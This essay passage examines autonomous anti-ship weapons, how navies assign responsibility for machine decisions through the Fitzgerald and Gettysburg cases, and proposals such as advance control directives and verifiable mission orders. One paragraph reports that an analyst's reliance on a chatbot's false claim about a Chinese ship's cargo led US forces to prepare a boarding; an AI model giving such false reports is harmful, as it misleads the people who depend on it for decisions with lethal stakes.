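The Navy never fired TASM in combat. It took the missiles off its warships in 1994 and later converted them to a newer version of the Tomahawk, according to CSIS. A U.S. Naval Institute history gives two reasons for the missile's short career. The fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way before the slow missile arrived.

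Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, later told Scharre that the missile could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant vessel. The Navy might have accepted that risk to neutral ships in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but in a smaller conflict a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also worried about wasting an expensive missile on empty sea when he might have to fight again the next day.

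McGrath's account is good evidence of how officers saw the missile but weaker evidence of why the Navy withdrew it. He was recalling his training decades later, and the Naval Institute's history does not mention merchant ships. The two accounts do overlap, because a fleet must identify a distant ship to be sure it is hostile.

The timing suggests other reasons too. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which removed the most likely war in which the Navy would have accepted the risk. That same year, the land-attack Tomahawk did well against Iraq, where 282 of 297 missiles transitioned to flight after launch. The Navy now had fewer enemy ships to worry about and an obvious use for missiles converted to land attack.

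TASM took only about half an hour to reach its maximum range, while some cruise missiles fly for hours. But even in half an hour, the enemy could leave the area and other ships could arrive, so the missile could hit a neutral ship.

The evidence that the Pentagon worried about mistaken attacks is clearer for LOCAAS, a small American weapon designed to search for missile launchers on land. It could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles. Work says that it passed its tests but that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A radio link would have helped, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to attack.

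### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

When Scharre asked McGrath what he most wanted in a future missile, he chose a data link over more autonomy. The current Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, has both. It can fly up to 500 nautical miles, and Lockheed Martin, which makes it, has published a video of a simulated attack. *Army of None* goes through the video in detail:

1. A satellite finds a group of enemy ships and sends their position to an American destroyer.
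2. A sailor fires two missiles at a cruiser in the group, and a fighter fires a third at an enemy destroyer.
3. The missiles receive updates by radio and then by satellite until they enter an area where neither communications nor GPS works.
4. They follow a planned route but make their own detours around two unexpected threats.
5. Near the target, one missile detects five objects and narrows them down to three.
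6. It compares those three with the description of its target, finds a match, and descends to just above the water to attack.

In this version, a person chooses the ship and the missile has to recognise it. The video does not explain how the missile narrows down the candidates. A mistake there could send it towards the wrong ship, and nobody could intervene.

The data link makes the target much easier to find. If LRASM is about as fast as TASM, it takes an hour to fly 500 nautical miles, and a 30-knot ship could by then be anywhere in a circle of 9,700 km². An update ten minutes before arrival cuts the circle to about 270 km². Jamming that starts early in the flight therefore leaves the missile a much larger area to search than jamming that starts near the end.

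Critics have questioned whether people really choose the target. In The New York Times, Markoff (2014) described a 2013 test off California in which a missile launched from a bomber lost contact with its operators halfway through its flight. He wrote that it then "decided which of three ships to attack" and hit an unmanned freighter. Before the article, Lockheed's description of LRASM used the word "autonomous" three times. The company later changed this to "semiautonomous" in several places, and eventually dropped both words.

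Scharre thinks the wording changed but the missile probably did not. Whether the missile chose its own target depends on what Lockheed meant by "predefined target". If the crew had specified which of the three ships to hit, the missile only had to recognise it, but if they had specified only that it hit an enemy ship, the missile made the choice itself. An observer watching the freighter explode could not tell which had happened.

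LRASM is becoming more common. The US Navy has received its 500th missile (Δημητράτος, 2026, *LRASM*). The first phase of flight tests on the F-35C carrier fighter ended in April (Bahtić, 2026, *US Navy moves forward with F-35C LRASM testing*). The Navy also plans to fit the missile to Air Force B-52 bombers (Lariosa, 2026, *U.S. Navy to Integrate LRASM into USAF's B-52 Strategic Bombers*).

Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM*, reports that the manufacturer of the missile's radio-frequency sensor has upgraded the sensor's software without changing the hardware. The upgrade may well make the missile better at finding the right ship, but an officer who learned how an earlier version behaved would need to know what had changed before relying on the new one.

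### Releasing a weapon and selecting a target

A person decides to release each of these weapons but does not always select the target. The table shows the difference, using Lockheed's account of LRASM.

| Weapon | What people decide | What they leave to the weapon | How long it acts alone | How far it reaches alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | Where to lay it | Exploding on contact | Possibly years | It stays in place |
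| BAT | Which ship to attack | Steering to that ship | Minutes | The length of its glide |
| CAPTOR | Where to lay it and what type of target to attack | Detecting a submarine, classifying it and attacking | As long as it remains active | 8,000 yards |
| TASM | Where to send it, based on a sighting | Finding a ship and attacking it | About 30 minutes, plus any search | 460 km |
| LRASM | Which ship to attack and the planned route | Making detours and recognising the ship | Up to about an hour, less with a working link | Up to 500 nautical miles |

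Work makes the same distinction between autonomous weapons and those with a human in the loop, which he calls semi-autonomous. He classifies TASM and CAPTOR as autonomous and BAT as semi-autonomous.

The distinction between a homing missile and one that finds its own target is less clear in practice than in theory, because it depends partly on what the crew knows. A TASM fired at a lone warship that a helicopter was still watching would have worked much like a homing missile, but one fired on an hour-old report would have searched for any ship it could find.

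The officer who releases an autonomous weapon therefore makes a different kind of decision, sending it into a bounded area and accepting what it may hit there. Work argues that this is enough human judgement if the officer knows how the weapon behaves and what else is in the area, including civilians, and if the attack stays within limits of space and time. He adds that people must take responsibility for any uncertainty about the result.

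The size of the search area alone is a poor guide to risk. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles (about 160 km²), slightly less than the 168 km² a CAPTOR could cover, yet the Pentagon accepted CAPTOR and rejected LOCAAS. The most plausible explanation is that deep water contains very few things that sound like a Soviet submarine, while a battlefield contains many vehicles that might look like a missile launcher. An officer can reasonably accept the risk of a mistake only after estimating how many harmless objects the weapon will encounter and how often it will misidentify one.

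### A vessel that patrols for weeks

In September 2026 the US Navy announced contracts for 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). In the same month the Royal Navy launched a heavyweight torpedo from its uncrewed submersible Excalibur (Barrett, 2026, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*). Vessels like these could carry weapons on patrol for far longer than any missile can fly, though neither the contracts nor the launch means that software will choose the targets.

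A patrolling vessel removes one of McGrath's objections to TASM. As Scharre notes, a drone that finds no target can return with its weapons unused, so a commander loses little by sending it out on weak evidence of a target. But a missile's fuel also limits how many ships it can encounter, and a patrolling vessel has no comparable limit.

Suppose an uncrewed vessel holds its position and can attack anything within 20 km. If merchant ships are as common as in the earlier example and move at 15 knots, about 2.2 will come within range every hour, or roughly 1,100 during a three-week patrol. If the software mistakes one merchant ship in 1,000 for an enemy and fires, the vessel will attack about one merchant ship per patrol on average. A missile with the same error rate, searching the 2,400 km² circle, would encounter about five merchant ships per launch and attack one about once every 200 launches.

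The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vessel, which can watch a doubtful contact for an hour or refer it to someone ashore, while a missile running out of fuel cannot. Time also matters less where little could be mistaken for the target, which is why a navy could leave CAPTOR active for long periods.

An officer who releases a vessel for three weeks cannot know what it will meet on the last day. A ceasefire may have begun, or a neutral convoy may have changed its route. The officer accepted the risk of an attack given the conditions at sea when the vessel was released.

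The Hague rule for drifting mines suggests letting the authority to fire expire. If an officer had to renew it every six hours after checking the traffic, each decision would cover about 13 merchant ships instead of 1,100. The officer would have a much better idea of the risk, but an enemy could disarm the vessel by jamming its radio for six hours.

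## USS Fitzgerald: whether a captain can answer for a machine's decision

If an uncrewed vessel attacks a neutral ship three weeks after an officer released it, somebody will have to answer for a decision that no person made at the time. American captains already answer for decisions they did not make. The best-known recent example is the destroyer USS Fitzgerald's 2017 collision, which killed seven sailors. The Navy applied a rule called responsibility of command to the ship's captain, and the same rule covers missile launches.

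### The collision and the punishments

In the early hours of 17 June 2017, Fitzgerald was crossing shipping lanes off Japan with three other vessels nearby. International rules required it to keep clear of all three. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock was officer of the deck, which put her in charge of the bridge. She and her assistant discussed turning to avoid a cargo ship, the ACX Crystal, but decided not to, partly because they had misidentified it. They saw the danger only about a minute before the ships collided.

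According to Pyle's summary, the Navy's investigators concluded that Coppock had failed to manoeuvre, sound the danger signal or try to reach the Crystal by radio. Navy procedures also required her to call the captain, but she did not, so he had no chance to correct her. The Crystal tore into Benson's cabin while he slept and injured his head, according to Navy Times' *Former Fitz CO bound for board of inquiry* (2019).

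Benson accepted full responsibility. ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice* reports that the commander of the Pacific Fleet fired him and gave him a letter of reprimand two months after the collision. In January 2018 the Navy charged him with negligent homicide. It brought similar charges against Coppock and two lieutenants, Natalie Combs and Irian Woodley, who had been on watch in the combat information centre.

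The Navy dropped the homicide charges after five months. USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges USS Fitzgerald Commander Junior Officers* (2018) reports that a hearing officer recommended no charges for the two lieutenants because he thought doing their jobs badly was not inherently criminal. He also pointed to the light punishment Coppock had received after pleading guilty to one count of dereliction of duty. The Navy then dropped every criminal charge against Woodley, but Benson and Combs still faced trial for negligently hazarding a vessel and for dereliction of duty resulting in death.

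The Navy dismissed the remaining charges in April 2019, before that trial could take place, and the Secretary of the Navy censured both officers, as the U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019) records. The letters have no legal weight and serve to shame an officer publicly, according to KPBS (2019). The Navy told the dead sailors' families only that there were "legal reasons" for the dismissal. One reason, according to Task & Purpose's *Captain of USS Fitzgerald during 2017 collision ordered to appear*, was that senior leaders had repeatedly blamed Benson for the deaths. Military law calls this unlawful command influence, because a superior's opinion may sway the officers who judge the case.

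In September 2019 the Navy ordered Benson before a board of inquiry, which could have made him retire one rank lower on a smaller pension. Two months later, USNI News' *Cmdr. Bryce Benson* reported that he would retire as a commander after all.

The Navy held Benson to account quickly by firing him, which required no proof of a crime, but fifteen months of prosecution produced no verdict on whether he had committed one. The charges were also narrower than the phrase "absolute responsibility" suggests. Prosecutors accused Benson of his own failures, such as not supervising the watch adequately and not approving an adequate watchbill (the list of who stands which watch), rather than of Coppock's mistake.

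The Navy also removed commanders at three levels above Benson. Combs's lawyer argued that many people shared the blame, because Fitzgerald had systemic problems with its equipment and training, caused by a pace of operations that a lieutenant like Combs had not set.

### Pyle's captain on trial

Pyle, the Navy lawyer who would apply responsibility of command to machines, wrote her paper two months after the Navy dropped the Fitzgerald case. It opens with an imagined trial in 2026. Everyone agrees that the accused captain did not make the fatal decision, which went against all her orders. An autonomous system misidentified an approaching vessel, misinterpreted its actions and did not alert her, and several of her crew died in the collision. Pyle then retells the Fitzgerald case so that the captain leaves an automated system steering the ship, as regulations allow, and the system makes the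 same mistake about the Crystal.

Her main argument is that if the Navy holds captains responsible for what unpredictable people do, it has no good reason to excuse them for what a more predictable machine does. An officer of the deck may be moody, distracted or disobedient, while a machine responds consistently, as its programmers have set it up to.

She adds that the captain's duties stay the same. Before a night passage through busy waters, a captain has to assess the route, approve the watchbill and arrange proper supervision. Pyle imagines a captain launching an autonomous system near a fishing fleet in which some boats have joined the fighting. That captain would have to assess the risk of misidentification, choose suitable technology and supervise it. A captain who neglected this would be derelict, much like one who approved a bad watchbill.

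Pyle finds three ways to prosecute such a captain under existing American law:

- A commander who uses a machine to break the law of war is liable for the result, as anyone is who commits a crime with a tool.
- A commander who fails to supervise the machine, or to learn what it can and cannot do, may be guilty of dereliction of duty.
- A commander whose carelessness kills someone may be guilty of negligent homicide. Military courts can convict for simple negligence, which is generally not enough for a homicide charge in a civilian court.

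Pyle admits that convictions would be difficult. In *United States v. Flaherty* (1953), a court convicted the senior passenger as well as the driver after negligent driving killed six soldiers. An Army review board overturned the passenger's conviction because a commander is guilty only if he actually knows that a subordinate is being criminally negligent. Pyle expects that prosecutors would similarly have to prove more than a machine's mistake. Where a criminal case would fail or be unjust, the Navy could still remove or censure the captain, as it did with Benson.

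She also sets substantial limits on "absolute" responsibility. A captain should not be liable for a predictable mistake if society accepted that risk when it approved the machine. A captain who advised against using the machine but was ordered to use it by a superior may bear less of the blame. Programmers, and the officials who told them what to build, may share the blame.

The argument is weakest on predictability. A single doctrine statement on an Aegis ship is predictable, though it may not be once it interacts with twenty others. But Pyle defines an autonomous decision-making machine as one that chooses its response by analysing data, with nothing predetermined. Such a machine can be consistent and still surprise the captain, who has not seen the data it learned from.

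A captain also knows an officer of the deck in ways no captain can know software. The captain has watched the officer on other nights, can ask what she would do if a ship failed to turn, and can take her off the watchbill. Pyle grants that a captain shapes sailors through training and trust and may have almost no control over the technology driving the ship, but thinks the machine's predictability makes up for this. Predictability can do so only if somebody has measured how the machine behaves and told the captain.

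### Why command responsibility does not fit software

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus objects to treating machines as subordinates. In a passage from *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* that Pyle quotes, he argues that command responsibility governs relationships between people. He says machines, however sophisticated, "are not analogous to soldiers", because they have no part in the relationships of authority and obedience that make up a chain of command.

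He is right about command responsibility in international criminal law, which is much narrower than the naval rule. It holds superiors responsible only if people under their effective control committed a war crime, and they knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

The best-known case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they killed an estimated 35,000 civilians. An American military commission convicted him in 1945 because the crimes were widespread and he had made no effective attempt to discover and control them. The commission thought it absurd, however, to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers had committed murder. A later Nuremberg tribunal that tried German generals required "a personal dereliction" by the commander.

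Each part of this test is hard to apply to software. A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, and software has none, so there may be no crime for the captain to have prevented. Even an officer who kills civilians through an honest mistake about the target has usually not committed a war crime. A navy also cannot punish software, although it can correct or withdraw a faulty program, which may prevent another death.

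Knowledge is the easiest part to apply, since a captain may have read a test report showing that a weapon often confuses fishing boats with patrol boats. But if the captain then launches it into a fishing fleet, the captain is at fault for the launch itself, and a prosecutor would not need a doctrine about subordinates to make the case.

This weakens Pyle's argument less than Leveringhaus's objection suggests, because she relies mainly on the naval rule that captains answer for everything under their command, including equipment. Under that rule, a captain answers for a machine even if it is not a subordinate. The objection does show that navies cannot claim the moral authority of the war crimes trials. Yamashita's judges condemned him for ignoring atrocities, and a captain whose software misreads a radar echo has done nothing comparable.

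### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned the military that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

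Pyle replies that there are many ways to hold someone responsible and that investigators have to work through the facts, as they do after any accident. This does not quite answer Sparrow, who asks whether anyone deserves the blame. A navy can certainly find someone to fire, as it could with Benson, without settling what that person deserves.

The size of the gap in responsibility depends on the machine. A captain who has approved a rule for firing at anything low, fast and heading for the ship has made a choice that others can judge. If the software determines what counts as a threat, the captain has chosen much less. But nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained missile fails in flight and hits a village, and few people conclude from this that all missiles are immoral. Sparrow needs to show that a machine's wrong choice differs morally from a mechanical failure, and it is debatable whether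 this is true of today's software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the damage to the operator's reputation protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

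Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies this idea to soldiers. She holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, understood the situation and could act on their intentions. Soldiers whose role has shrunk until they can do none of these are not morally responsible, although their names may well be on the order.

Sparrow and Elish can both be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an institution under pressure may blame whoever is easiest to identify. On a warship that will usually be the captain, because naval tradition already holds the captain responsible for everything.

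### Deciding in advance and signing for it

As a remedy, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander decides before a mission what an autonomous system may do when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. One of her less controversial examples is a set of rules for smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

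Most of the work happens before the commander signs. The commander goes through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They slow the simulation down for a fast system so that a person can follow each decision, and speed it up for a system that spends weeks crossing an ocean so that the commander keeps paying attention.

Devitt would put the following into the finished directive, among other things:

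- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
- the weather, terrain and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals and willingness to take risks
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which behaviour the commander has authorised
- what the system must record for investigators

Dividing responsibility between manufacturer and commander addresses part of Elish's worry. Devitt also argues that a commander who received incomplete or misleading information has not truly consented to the directive and cannot be morally responsible for the result. She still wants a particular officer to answer for each deployment. Australia has considered making the company liable when a self-driving car's software causes a crash, but Devitt thinks war is different because other countries need to know which person is responsible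 for an attack.

Advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a good deal of evidence that they often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients find it hard to foresee what they will face. Devitt replies that machines are easier to limit than medical emergencies and will not depart from what the commander signed. That consistency also has a drawback, because a doctor may realise that a patient would never have wanted the directive to apply in a particular case, whereas a machine will carry it out.

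A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California has worked on a more technical version, with funding from the missile manufacturer Raytheon. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a mission order that both an officer and a computer can read. The order divides the mission into phases, such as searching, warning and attacking. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, for example when continuing would break one of the order's limits. The order specifies what happens next in each case.

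This simple structure lets a computer check the whole order. One of the group's missions, the rescue of a sailor who has fallen overboard, has eight phases with three outcomes each, so there are 24 branches to check. A mission that went through each phase once could unfold in at most 3⁸, or 6,561, ways, which is very few for a computer. Repeated phases add more ways, so every loop needs a condition that ends it, such as a time limit or low fuel.

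The researchers had learned this from their own underwater vehicles. In the 1990s, they built control software for a vehicle called Phoenix that imitated human reasoning, but they could not in general prove that it would carry out a given mission correctly. They gave a later vehicle, Aries, simpler logic, which let them check its missions by going through every possible outcome.

Brutzman and colleagues write the rules of engagement into the order as limits, such as areas where the vehicle may not fire and times when its permission expires. Software then checks the order for contradictions and omissions. An officer should approve the order only if he or she can honestly say, "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission". The officer signs it digitally, and a tamper-resistant record of all messages would show whether any had gone missing. If an enemy captured the vehicle and used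 it to attack a neutral ship, the navy could show that no commander had ordered the attack, although the neutral government would have to trust the navy's records.

Checking an order is easier than checking the vehicle that will carry it out. Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, lists two rules that his group's formal logic cannot express. A vehicle should be able to recognise every limit in its order and achieve every goal. Software could confirm that an order forbids attacks on hospital ships without detecting that the vehicle can't recognise one. Engineers could check the order against a list of the vehicle's abilities, but they would need trials at sea to find out whether the list was accurate.

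The group describes this danger in a scenario where an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's radar signals. Vehicles that respond immediately to the signals attack the ship. Vehicles with a properly checked order compare the signals with other evidence and do not attack, because the order requires human permission and they don't have it. The scenario is a good argument for asking a person, but it provides little evidence of how well a checked order would work if the vehicle had permission to fire by itself. By 2020 the group had run the sailor-overboard mission in simulation, and it wrote that year that its missions still needed full demonstrations.

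### An order, a flare and four deaths

The following order is invented and loosely based on another of the group's missions, in which a vehicle protects a merchant ship from pirates. In their version a person must order the use of lethal force. In this one, a destroyer's captain lets an armed uncrewed boat fire by itself:

1. Go to the merchant ship and stay within one nautical mile of it until 6 a.m.
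2. If a small craft comes within 1,000 metres of the merchant ship, warn it twice by loudspeaker and searchlight.
3. If the craft ignores both warnings and then opens fire, fire at it.

The captain also forbids the boat to fire at a craft that has turned away or is inside a marked fishing ground, and requires it to call the destroyer if its sensors disagree. The order passes every logic check.

At 3 a.m. a fishing vessel with a dead engine drifts towards the merchant ship. Its crew do not understand the warnings and fire a distress flare. The armed boat's software classifies the flare as gunfire, the sensor readings match that classification, and the boat kills four people. Each step follows the order, given that mistake.

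Who is at fault depends on what investigators find:

| What happened before the mission | Who is mainly at fault | What the captain could fairly face |
|---|---|---|
| The captain read a test report about flares and sent the boat anyway | The captain | Prosecution for dereliction or negligent homicide |
| The captain forgot to mark the fishing ground where the vessel was drifting | The captain | Loss of command, perhaps prosecution for dereliction |
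| The office that bought the software kept the test report from captains | Officials in that office | Little or no blame |
| An admiral ordered the mission after the captain objected to the risk | The admiral | Less blame than the admiral |
| Everyone did their job, and the navy had knowingly accepted a small rate of such errors | No individual, though the navy accepted the risk | No liability, on Pyle's view |

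The state is responsible for the attack in every case and may owe compensation. The navy could also fire the captain in every case, and in the last three, firing the captain would be close to what Elish describes. Signed records would help investigators establish what the captain knew and who insisted on the mission, but they might not explain why the software mistook a flare for gunfire.

Sparrow's gap remains in the last row. Suppose tests had shown that the boat would wrongly kill someone once in 200 missions. If 50 captains each sent it on 20 missions, the navy should expect about five such attacks, and each captain would have about a 10 per cent chance of being in command for at least one. The officials who approved the boat could have predicted these deaths, but a few unlucky captains would answer for them. It would be fairest to hold those officials accountable for the error rate they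 accepted, although navies find it much easier to remove one captain than to reopen a purchasing decision.

### Whether accountability prevents delegation

Being responsible for a launch does not stop a captain from delegating it to software. Captains already delegate to officers of the deck and answer for what they do, even when an officer ignores the rules, as happened on Fitzgerald. If a captain would lose command over a mistake by either an officer or the software, he or she has a reason to choose whichever makes fewer mistakes, and that might be the software.

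The penalties may not be equal, however. Let *p*ₒ and *p*ₘ be the chances of a fatal mistake by an officer and by a machine, and let *C*ₒ and *C*ₘ be what each mistake would cost the captain. A captain who thought only about his or her career would prefer the machine when

*p*ₘ × *C*ₘ < *p*ₒ × *C*ₒ

If a machine's mistake would harm the captain three times as much as an officer's, the machine would have to err less than a third as often as the officer for the captain to be better off relying on it.

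A captain probably risks more by handing a decision to software than to an officer. Coppock, Fitzgerald's officer of the deck, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and took a share of the blame for the collision. If software had been steering the ship, there would have been no officer of the deck to plead guilty, and investigators would have looked harder at the captain who switched it on. A captain also knows much better how often a familiar officer makes mistakes than how often new software does.

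This argument is about incentives, and one case cannot show how strongly captains feel them. Crews may also be cautious because they do not fully understand the software, as Montgomery found with Aegis operators. Fear of blame can even lead captains to favour automation. The captain of USS Stark lost his career after a missile attack in which the ship's automatic gun was on stand-by.

Pyle welcomes the idea that responsibility will deter commanders from using machines whose results are uncertain, but she warns that the threat of liability could also keep them from using more accurate technology and so put sailors at risk. Whether this caution is useful depends largely on what captains know. Captains who have seen good test results can accept the safe uses and avoid the dangerous ones, but without those results they will probably avoid both.

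A navy that wanted its captains to delegate more to software could therefore keep responsibility of command but change how it works in practice. It would have to give captains the software's error rates and promise not to end their careers over a mistake it had accepted in advance. That promise would be hard to keep after a disaster. In the Fitzgerald case, the Navy's leaders blamed Benson so often that they helped cause his prosecution to fail.

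## USS Gettysburg and a false AI report on a Chinese ship: errors with humans in charge

Captains who don't want to be held responsible for software's decisions can make every launch decision themselves. This prevents a wrongful attack only if they are likely to notice a mistake. In December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy fighters and shot one down. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst had relied on a chatbot's false claim about its cargo. That operation was a planned interception, not a missile launch, but it shows how a machine's error can get past several people who each have the power to stop it.

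### A week in the Red Sea

The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman led its group of warships into the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to fight the Houthis. Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser under Captain Justin Hodges, ran the group's missile defence, while an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. Shukla (2026) argues in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that splitting the work this way was safe only if the two ships trained together and followed the same procedures. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, drew mainly on the US Navy's investigation, which it released with heavy redactions in December 2025.

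The two ships had trained together very little. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Its officers took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis, on 21 December. The crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but the slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other.

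Two systems should still have helped the crew recognise friendly jets. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and identification friend or foe (IFF) is the ship's coded electronic challenge. Both were unreliable on Gettysburg. The watch log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. There were five more in the last five hours, and each time the crew reset the system without telling the group's commanders, whose standing orders required every ship to have working IFF.

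The times below are in UTC and come mostly from Shukla. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the first shot about a minute later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, for about three hours |
| 18:17 | Strike aircraft take off from the carrier |
| 18:21 | An early-warning aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles, and fighters go to intercept them |
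| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons; eight more threats approach the group |
| 21:51 | The strike aircraft have landed, but some fighters and tankers stay in the air |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two contacts coming towards the group |
| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging and fires its first missile |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires again, about 40 seconds after the first shot |

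### What the captain thought he was shooting at

The two contacts were Super Hornets returning to land on the carrier, and one was a tanker that had just refuelled the other. People aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Hodges later told investigators he had been surprised when the group reassigned some strike jets to air defence, and he had called his superiors to object.

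The watch in the combat information centre had also changed while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so two jets without a friendly label appeared to them as unknown contacts. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The jets may therefore have seemed to appear suddenly. The Houthis had counterattacked earlier than the crew expected, and Business Insider reports some confusion about whether that attack had ended.

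Hodges therefore seems to have believed that his own side's jets were no longer in the air, that the Houthis might still be attacking, and that two cruise missiles were coming in. If all this had been true, he would have been right to fire. He decided to fire in self-defence, and his tactical action officer and anti-air warfare coordinator were involved in the decision.

The first jet was flying at 300 knots and passing through 2,000 feet. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled both from the water. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

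Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The Associated Press reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The aviators said it ran out of thrust, passed them and exploded in the sea, which doesn't rule out a late attempt by the ship to stop it. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The ship's helicopter was close by during both launches. Its crew was wearing night-vision goggles, and nobody had warned them.

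### What the investigators blamed

The investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged it wrong given the information Hodges had, but accepted that some of the events that limited his choices were beyond his control. They also criticised sailors for trusting the ship's technology too much and for failing to raise concerns.

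According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, watch officers across the group had both the information and the time to prevent the shootdown. Captains facing ballistic missile attacks in the same sea spoke of having 9 to 20 seconds, but a shortage of time cannot be the main explanation for the Gettysburg shootdown.

The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The group operated under command by negation, which gave the admiral a veto. After the first launch, the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

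That was about seven times the gap between the two shots. If the officers on the carrier were too slow to veto a human captain, a person supervising an automatic weapon could easily be too slow as well. Shukla thinks that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known faults were a reason for tighter control from above.

Some of the fault was in the software. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond Gettysburg, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the incident, says that, as a last safeguard, the ship automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and will not fire if it gets a valid military reply. If that is correct, the software could have blocked the launch despite Hodges's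 order, but the safeguard depended on the equipment that had been failing all week.

### Why it mattered that nobody knew the equipment was broken

A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly replies nearly always get through. Let *f* be the share of friendly aircraft whose reply fails to appear on the ship's screens. A missile never replies, so a missing reply multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by

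1 / *f*

Suppose the odds that a contact is a missile are one to ten before the challenge. If the equipment misses one friendly reply in 100, silence raises those odds to ten to one, or 91 per cent. If it misses half of them, silence raises the odds only to one to five, or 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest how much not knowing about the fault could mislead an operator who had just come on watch.

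Even 17 per cent would be enough to justify firing if a captain counted only lives and had to choose at once between firing and holding fire. With a jet's crew of two and the 37 sailors who died on USS Stark, the threshold from the earlier calculation is 2 / (2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. But Hodges could also have asked the carrier whether it had jets coming in to land. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so somebody in the group knew the answer. The investigators' criticism is most convincing on this point, because asking would have taken little effort.

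Software following the hypothetical doctrine statement described earlier would not have fired on the first jet. That statement permits firing only at contacts lower than 100 metres and faster than 200 metres per second, and the jet was at about 610 metres, flying at 154 metres per second. With a rule broad enough to cover slow drones at that height, the software could have fired, especially if the rule relied on a missing IFF reply. Like the case of the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down, this one is better evidence for having software warn officers that an identification may be wrong than for letting it fire. A warning that the supposed missile was unusually high and slow would have given Hodges a reason to make the radio call.

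Another crew in the Red Sea made the same mistake as Gettysburg's. In February 2024 a German warship fired missiles at an American Reaper drone, but a technical malfunction kept them from reaching it.

### What happened to the captain

Several reports stated that the Navy "relieved" Hodges in January 2025. The word need not mean he was dismissed, because in naval usage a new captain relieves the old one at every change of command. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that Hodges took command of the ship in February 2023 and handed it over at the end of January 2025. *USS Truman Commander Fired After Collision with Merchant Ship near Suez Canal* (2025) reports that the handover had been planned.

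The Navy did fire the carrier's captain, the subject of the same article, after a collision that injured nobody. The contrast weakens the idea that a serious mistake reliably ends a captain's career. The Navy may still have punished Hodges in some other way. Officials told reporters that they had taken "accountability actions" but blacked out names and penalties in the published report, and one said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know who had been held accountable.

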